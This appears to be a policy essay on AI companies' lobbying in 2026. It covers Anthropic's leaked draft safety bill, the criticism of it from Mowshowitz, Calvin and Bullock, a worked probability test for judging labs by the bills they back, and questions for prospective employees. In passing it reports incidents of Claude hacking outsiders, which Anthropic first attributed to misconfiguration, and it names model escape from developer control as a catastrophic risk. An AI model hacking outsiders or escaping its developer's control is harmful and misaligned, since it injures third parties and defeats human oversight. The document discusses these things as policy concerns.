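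The framework included a condition on preemption. Anthropic wrote that Congress should not override state law unless it passed a federal law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today." Even then, Anthropic wrote, the override should be "surgical" and leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety.

Amodei says Anthropic was the first large AI company to support testing backed by a real power to stop a release, and that nobody pressed it to do so. The first claim is doubtful, because OpenAI advocated licenses for powerful models in 2023, and a government that can refuse a license can stop a release. But OpenAI had retreated from that idea by the time Anthropic made its proposal, which was much more detailed.

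### The leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) sets out its main terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to order the block, and no other agency could suspend a model.

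Independent evaluators registered with Commerce would check the labs' models. The labs could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. But Hashim pointed out that evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. This problem would also weaken the court procedure, because the government would depend on those auditors for much of what it knew about a model.

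Nathan Calvin of Encode, the lawyer whose documents OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, said the draft made him "viscerally angry." It would have required the court to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model in use. It would also have overridden the main California, New York and Illinois safety laws and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model.

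The critics liked parts of the draft. Hashim thought it was better than the FRONTIER Act on security inside the labs, models that escape containment and the risks of automating AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than that bill in some ways and weaker in others, but he doubted that it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced.

The draft also fell short of Anthropic's own framework. In June the company had written that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators, but the bill it circulated in October would have prevented the Commerce Department from setting them. Anthropic had also said that Congress should override the states only with a law as strong as the framework, and this draft was weaker.

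### Anthropic's first reply

Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered within days. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, that only a few had received the draft, and that it didn't include everything the company hoped for. He conceded that the language on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.

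In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it wants, and that everyone expects the final law to be a compromise from there. Anthropic would therefore presumably have accepted a law weaker than its draft.

Cimino said the company had taken the 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds directly from California law. This is true but a weak defense, because SB 53 uses them to define the risks a developer must plan for, while Anthropic's draft used them to decide when the government could stop a model. It makes sense to require more certainty before stopping a model than before requiring a plan, but a government that must wait until a disaster of that size is imminent may well act too late.

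The most serious disagreement was over the courts. Cimino wanted a judge to be able to act quickly, as judges can in emergencies involving workplace safety or dangerous chemicals, but he also wanted companies protected from abuse of a substantial power. Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, and that even in workplace emergencies a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to take a model down first and argue about it afterward.

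Amodei later offered a better argument for going through a court. In December he wrote that agencies with unlimited power to block products often become lax because nobody forces them to be rigorous, whereas an agency that must justify its decisions to a judge has to work carefully. He asked critics not to automatically dismiss such views as self-interest, since Anthropic knows from experience how models are tested and released. His point about judicial review is reasonable, but Mowshowitz's proposal also ends up before a judge. Their disagreement is about whether the public should be exposed to the model before the judge rules. Amodei's argument also doesn't justify telling the court to weigh the harms of blocking a model while ignoring the harms of allowing it.

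### Amodei's replies

Calvin then published a list of nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints it with Amodei's answer. Several reasons concerned the company's business, such as its huge deals for computing power, and others concerned its dealings with lawmakers. Besides the draft bill, Calvin cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked this claim back.

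Amodei agreed that Anthropic had handled the letter and the draft badly, but he thought the sacrifices it had made for safety "far outweigh" Calvin's list. His examples included helping to pass SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, supporting export controls and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz accepted that these were substantial sacrifices, though he suspected that other considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Anthropic had just filed to go public, which gave it a new reason to dislike any law that would let the government quickly withdraw its main product.

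On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for much more than the leaked draft had offered. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes his proposals, which included mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license, and a waiting period before a powerful new model could help build its successors. Anthropic already observes a 14-day wait of this kind, so such a rule might be less of a burden for Anthropic than for its competitors. A government power to block even a lab's internal use of a model would be a greater sacrifice for Anthropic.

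Anthropic didn't invent these ideas in response to the criticism, though the timing of the later essay looks suspicious because it came six weeks after the leak and a few weeks after Democrats had won both houses of Congress. Amodei had published a first essay on slowing AI development before the leak, and Cimino mentioned in October that the company was still working out whether it could turn that essay into law.

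| Question | June framework | Leaked draft, October | Amodei, November 30 and early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a dangerous model? | The government, with safeguards against misuse | A federal court, if Commerce proves an imminent catastrophe | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| Who checks the evaluators? | Governments and industry set standards | Evaluators certify themselves | Government agencies test models or license others to do so |
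| What happens to state safety laws? | Congress overrides them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Congress overrides the main ones and stops states from suspending models | Federal law serves mainly as a floor |

In the December post, Amodei admitted that Anthropic should not have made the draft look like a complete bill and that its preemption clause was too broad. He said he had not read the draft himself because the company was not seriously trying to pass it. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington, working as hard as he had on SB 1047.

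This makes deliberate deception less likely, but it is an awkward defense. The congressional offices that received the draft had no way of knowing that Anthropic's chief executive hadn't read it, and they could have copied its language into a law. The defense also conflicts with his claim, in the same post, that what Anthropic advocates in every setting fully matches what it publishes, since he had just conceded that the two didn't match on preemption.

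Amodei promised that Anthropic would support state and federal bills or propose amendments to them, depending on how well they matched his principles, and said people would soon see it do so. According to 凤凰网, he also expects to be deeply involved in lawmaking in the coming months. He did not name any bills, although the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act already contain much of what he asked for.

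## How much a lobbying record should count when trusting or joining a lab

Someone deciding whether to trust a lab wants to know how it will behave in future, and its past lobbying is one piece of evidence. A lab that would accept binding rules might well support a given bill, but so might a lab that wouldn't. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the first kind of lab is to support the bill than the second, a comparison people often skip.

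### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, 50 of 100 labs would accept binding safety rules. An observer can't tell which ones, so each lab has a 50% chance of being an accepting one. When a costly bill comes up, 60% of the accepting labs and 20% of the others support it. The supporters are then 30 accepting labs and 10 others, so a lab that supports the bill has a 75% chance of being an accepting one. The opponents are 20 accepting labs and 40 others, so opposition lowers the chance to 33%.

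If the bill is popular and easy to back, 90% of the accepting labs might support it, along with 80% of the others. The supporters would be 45 accepting labs and 40 others, so a lab's support would raise the chance that it is an accepting lab only from 50% to 53%. Four separate endorsements of such bills would raise the chance to 62%, which is still lower than after a single endorsement of the costly bill. The 62% would be too high if the endorsements came together. OpenAI made its four California endorsements of September 2026 in a single statement, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

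Opposing the mild bill lowers the chance that a lab is an accepting one to 33%, the same as opposing the burdensome bill. Opposition to a mild bill is especially strong evidence against a lab only if accepting labs almost never oppose it. If 98% of accepting labs would back the bill, a lab that opposes it has a 9% chance of being an accepting lab.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who distrusts all companies and starts at 20% would reach only 43% after seeing a lab back the costly bill. So two people can agree about everything a lab has done and still disagree about whether to trust it.

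Supporting regulation became much easier politically during 2026. Bullock traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The administration had mainly tried to override state safety laws, but its senior officials were soon considering compulsory licenses for frontier models. On September 9, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk surged in the following days and the heads of several labs called for a slowdown.

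Anthropic's opposition to federal preemption in 2025 is therefore better evidence than the same position would have been a year later. OpenAI published its four endorsements on the day Coxon announced his resignation, so it can't have been reacting to the uproar that followed, but opinion had already been shifting for months.

A bill's popularity only partly determines how much a lab gives up by supporting it, because bills also differ in what they require. The federal bills of December 2026 would require much more of labs than SB 53 does. A lab that endorsed the SAFE AI Act in full would be agreeing to government evaluators on its premises and to liability for what its models do, which would be a real sacrifice however well the bill polls. So it makes sense to discount late support for weak bills, but not all late support.

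### Objections to the test

A lab may oppose a bill because the bill would make AI less safe. Bullock opposes weak regulation, and he still wanted Congress to reject the Great American AI Act as written. He admired the federal half of the draft, which let the Commerce Department write detailed rules, set minimum standards for safety documents and license auditors. No state agency has the staff or expertise to do these things well. He thought the country needed to start building that expertise at once, because it can't be built during a crisis.

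Bullock objected to the clause overriding state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The sponsors may have meant only the handful of state laws on catastrophic risk, and he would have accepted that trade. But he expected courts to consider what a state law does, not just how it is worded. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court found that California's ban on selling certain pork in effect regulated slaughterhouses in a way federal law didn't allow. By the same reasoning, the draft might have overridden a child-safety law for chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock worried most about future laws. States would probably have passed stronger ones in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the dangers became harder to deny, and the draft would have blocked them.

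Anyone who accepts this argument should expect careful labs to back such a bill less often than careless ones. If the invented figures were 30% for careful labs and 60% for careless ones, a lab's support would lower the chance that it is careful from 50% to 33%. So an observer has to judge the bill before judging the lab, and people who disagree about preemption will draw opposite conclusions from the same endorsement.

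The test still works despite this because an honest opponent can usually say what changes would win its support. Bullock named narrower preemption, protection for employees who report serious dangers that break no law, and a clear penalty for labs that ignore their auditors. If a lab publishes a similar list, anyone can check whether it supports the bill once legislators make those changes. Anthropic largely passed this check on SB 1047, while OpenAI named no such changes in its letter.

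Defenders of Anthropic say that bargaining can achieve more than refusing to compromise, and Amodei has defended his own compromises on these grounds. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long pseudonymous critique, concedes that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. A lab that lawmakers regard as extremist or irrelevant won't get much passed.

This is true of politics generally, but it makes compromise poor evidence of a lab's sincerity. A lab may ask for a weaker bill because it thinks nothing stronger can pass, or because it wants a weak bill. To tell which, an observer needs to know what the lab first asked for and whether its concessions achieved anything. The concessions on SB 1047 did not prevent a veto, whereas the milder SB 53 became law. A lab that opens negotiations with a weak draft, as Anthropic did with the bill that leaked in October 2026,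 has a harder time defending it as a necessary compromise, because it concedes before bargaining begins.

A lab may also support a bill to burden its rivals. If this led 50% of the insincere labs in the example to back the costly bill, instead of 20%, support would raise the chance that a lab is sincere only to about 55%. A legislator needn't care much about the motive, since a good rule is still good if a company backs it for selfish reasons. A job candidate should care more, because a lab that wants rules only when they hurt its competitors will probably resist the next rule that hurts itself. Support is better evidence of sincerity when the bill requires work that the lab isn't already doing.

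Much lobbying happens in private, and labs choose what to publish. The terms of Anthropic's draft bill, for example, became public only through a leak. Few companies would pretend to oppose a safety bill they privately support, so public opposition can be taken more or less at face value. Public support is weaker evidence of a lab's real position, especially if the lab won't release its letters to lawmakers.

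Finally, labs that know people judge them by their lobbying can stage endorsements, and they have a motive to, since a reputation for safety attracts staff. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had benefited most from researchers' worries about recklessness elsewhere, and that Jan Leike was not the first leader to move there from OpenAI. If an endorsement required little sacrifice and helped a lab hire a few sought-after researchers, the lab would gain far more than it gave up.

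Staging an endorsement is much harder when the bill would significantly burden the lab, or when nobody knows yet whether it will pass. A lab could give $20 million to a super PAC's opponents purely for show, as a cynic might say Anthropic did, but most would choose a less expensive gesture. If labs stage enough endorsements to get good bills passed, the public still gains binding rules, even though it can no longer learn much from the endorsements about which labs are sincere.

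### The case of xAI

Another objection is that lobbyists and policy staff don't run a lab's safety work, so their positions reveal little about it. xAI is a good test because Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 in August 2024, when most of the industry was fighting it. By the reasoning above, his support should count heavily in the lab's favor.

xAI's safety record is poor all the same. SB 53 requires it to publish a safety framework, and Bullock describes the result as "barebones," with only cursory and general descriptions of how the company reduces risk. xAI's competitors typically publish much more. The law gives California no realistic way to demand better, because a company can comply by covering the required topics without saying anything meaningful about them. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades labs on many indicators, gave xAI a D in both of its 2025 editions, well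 below Anthropic and OpenAI.

Musk controls both the company's politics and its safety budget, so a gap between policy staff and engineers can't explain this. A better explanation is that Musk may sincerely want a law that binds everyone but, without one, be unwilling to spend heavily on safety while his rivals race ahead. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), Joe Benton, who left in August 2026, describes how competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. Musk may also have had less admirable reasons, since a bill that slowed the leading labs would have helped a new competitor.

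A lab's support for a bill, whatever the motive, is evidence about how it will treat future laws, but much weaker evidence about how it tests its models now. The Future of Life Institute's index already includes a comparison of labs' policy positions, so adding a lobbying record to the index's overall grade counts part of the lobbying twice.

### How people have used the record in career decisions

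Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders had already left OpenAI when it opposed SB 1047. In August 2024 they wrote to Governor Newsom and California legislators that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, honestly and responsibly. Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, they wrote, but opposed it once there was an actual bill. OpenAI replied that they had mischaracterized its position. Their letter is a clear example of judging a lab by its lobbying, but the lobbying confirmed a judgment they had already formed from what they saw inside the company.

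Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, would give a good lobbying record almost no weight. In an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he recalls that Altman and Amodei gave speeches to the UN Security Council very similar to his own, but he thinks their companies' actions don't match. He also doubts that enough regulation will arrive in time "even while the companies ask for it." On this view, a lab can take the right position on every bill and still be part of a race that no company is prepared to run safely.

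Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all employees' access to information and resources. But he argues that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He has an interest here too, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit developing safer AI, and wants researchers to join organizations like it. His argument is weakest on what happens after careful people leave. Benton reports that many of his former colleagues fear less conscientious people would replace them if they left. He left anyway to join METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems from outside.

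Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treats lobbying more as a duty than as evidence. Lab leaders often justify building dangerous technology by saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (Soares, 2026), he says he isn't sure whether that justifies building it, but he is confident that anyone who builds it on those grounds must also do everything in their power to "change the circumstances." By that standard, a lab that uses the race as its excuse has to work hard to end it. Endorsing SB 53 falls far short of that, and backing modest bills while asking for changes to stronger ones isn't enough either.

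Other skeptics think this expects too much of companies. They argue that labs are ordinary profit-seeking firms, whatever their founders intended, because only investors and large technology companies can pay for the computing power that frontier models need. A lab that put safety ahead of profit would lose that money and fall behind. In their view, a lab's policy team will therefore support rules that suit the business and resist those that don't, as corporate lobbyists do in any other industry. Anthropic's opposition to preemption doesn't fit this theory easily, although a cynic could explain it as a way to improve the company's reputation.

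A company has its own reasons to fund technical safety work, which often improves its products, but it has less reason to support rules that constrain it. A lobbying record should therefore count most for someone joining a lab's policy team, because that person would contribute to the lab's future lobbying.

The best case for joining comes from someone who shares the skeptics' fears. In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was going to Anthropic to help decide how its Claude models should behave. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. But he expected other companies to build it anyway. He thought the world was somewhat better with Anthropic in it, because a frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as showing what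 good testing looks like, sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting regulation.

Carlsmith barely relied on the lobbying record. He wrote that he didn't know the details of Anthropic's policy work and might well have pushed harder for regulation himself. He also didn't think the decision to join depended on whether the company as a whole did more good than harm, as long as his own work there did good. That position is reasonable for a specialist with a particular job in mind, but harder to defend for a general engineer, whose main effect may be to help the company build stronger models faster.

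Some evidence suggests that employees can influence labs from inside. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause training while they investigated dangerous incidents, partly because of such concerns. But both were reportedly still working on more powerful models, and the signatories had used a public letter, while people who accept these jobs usually expect to exert influence more quietly.

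### Questions to ask before accepting an offer

A candidate has more leverage after receiving an offer than at any later time, and can ask questions that a journalist couldn't get answered. The questions should be specific enough that the answers could turn out to be false, which makes them far more useful than "Do you support regulation?" Stein-Perlman's *Asks for Anthropic* is a good model because it makes numbered requests about particular policies, such as clearer protections for models that reach a given level of danger.

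1. Which pending bill does the company support as written? If it supports none, which changes would win its support?
2. May I read the letters and draft bills that it has sent to lawmakers in the past year, including the unpublished ones?
3. When did a trade association last lobby against a safety bill on the company's behalf, and did the company disagree in public?
4. Which rule that the company supported has since cost it money or delayed a release?
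5. Who approves a position on a bill, and does the head of safety see the text before it goes out?
6. What can I publish or tell a legislator without permission, and will any agreement stop me from criticizing the company after I leave?
7. What would make the company halt a training run or withdraw a model, and who could overrule that decision?

Amodei's admission that he hadn't read his own company's draft bill shows why the fifth question matters. Carlsmith settled terms on the sixth before he started at Anthropic. He needs approval to write about his work there but can otherwise write freely, including about AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. A recruiter may have a legitimate reason to refuse the second request, since congressional offices often expect confidentiality. The candidate can then ask to speak to someone on the policy team, and should give less weight to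 the company's published positions if the answer is still no.

Even with good answers, the candidate also has to consider what the job would accomplish and what they could do elsewhere, perhaps at an outside evaluator, in government or at a nonprofit. Carlsmith took seriously the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care most about AI safety, which leaves other institutions short of them and exposes the whole field to one company's mistakes. He also expected colleagues and money to affect his judgment. Owning shares in a lab gives a person a financial reason not to believe that it should slow down, so he planned to keep his finances comfortable even if he left or the shares lost their value. He said in advance that finding he could no longer write publicly as much as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. A candidate who cares about lobbying could likewise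 write down, before starting the job, which position on which bill would be enough to make them resign.
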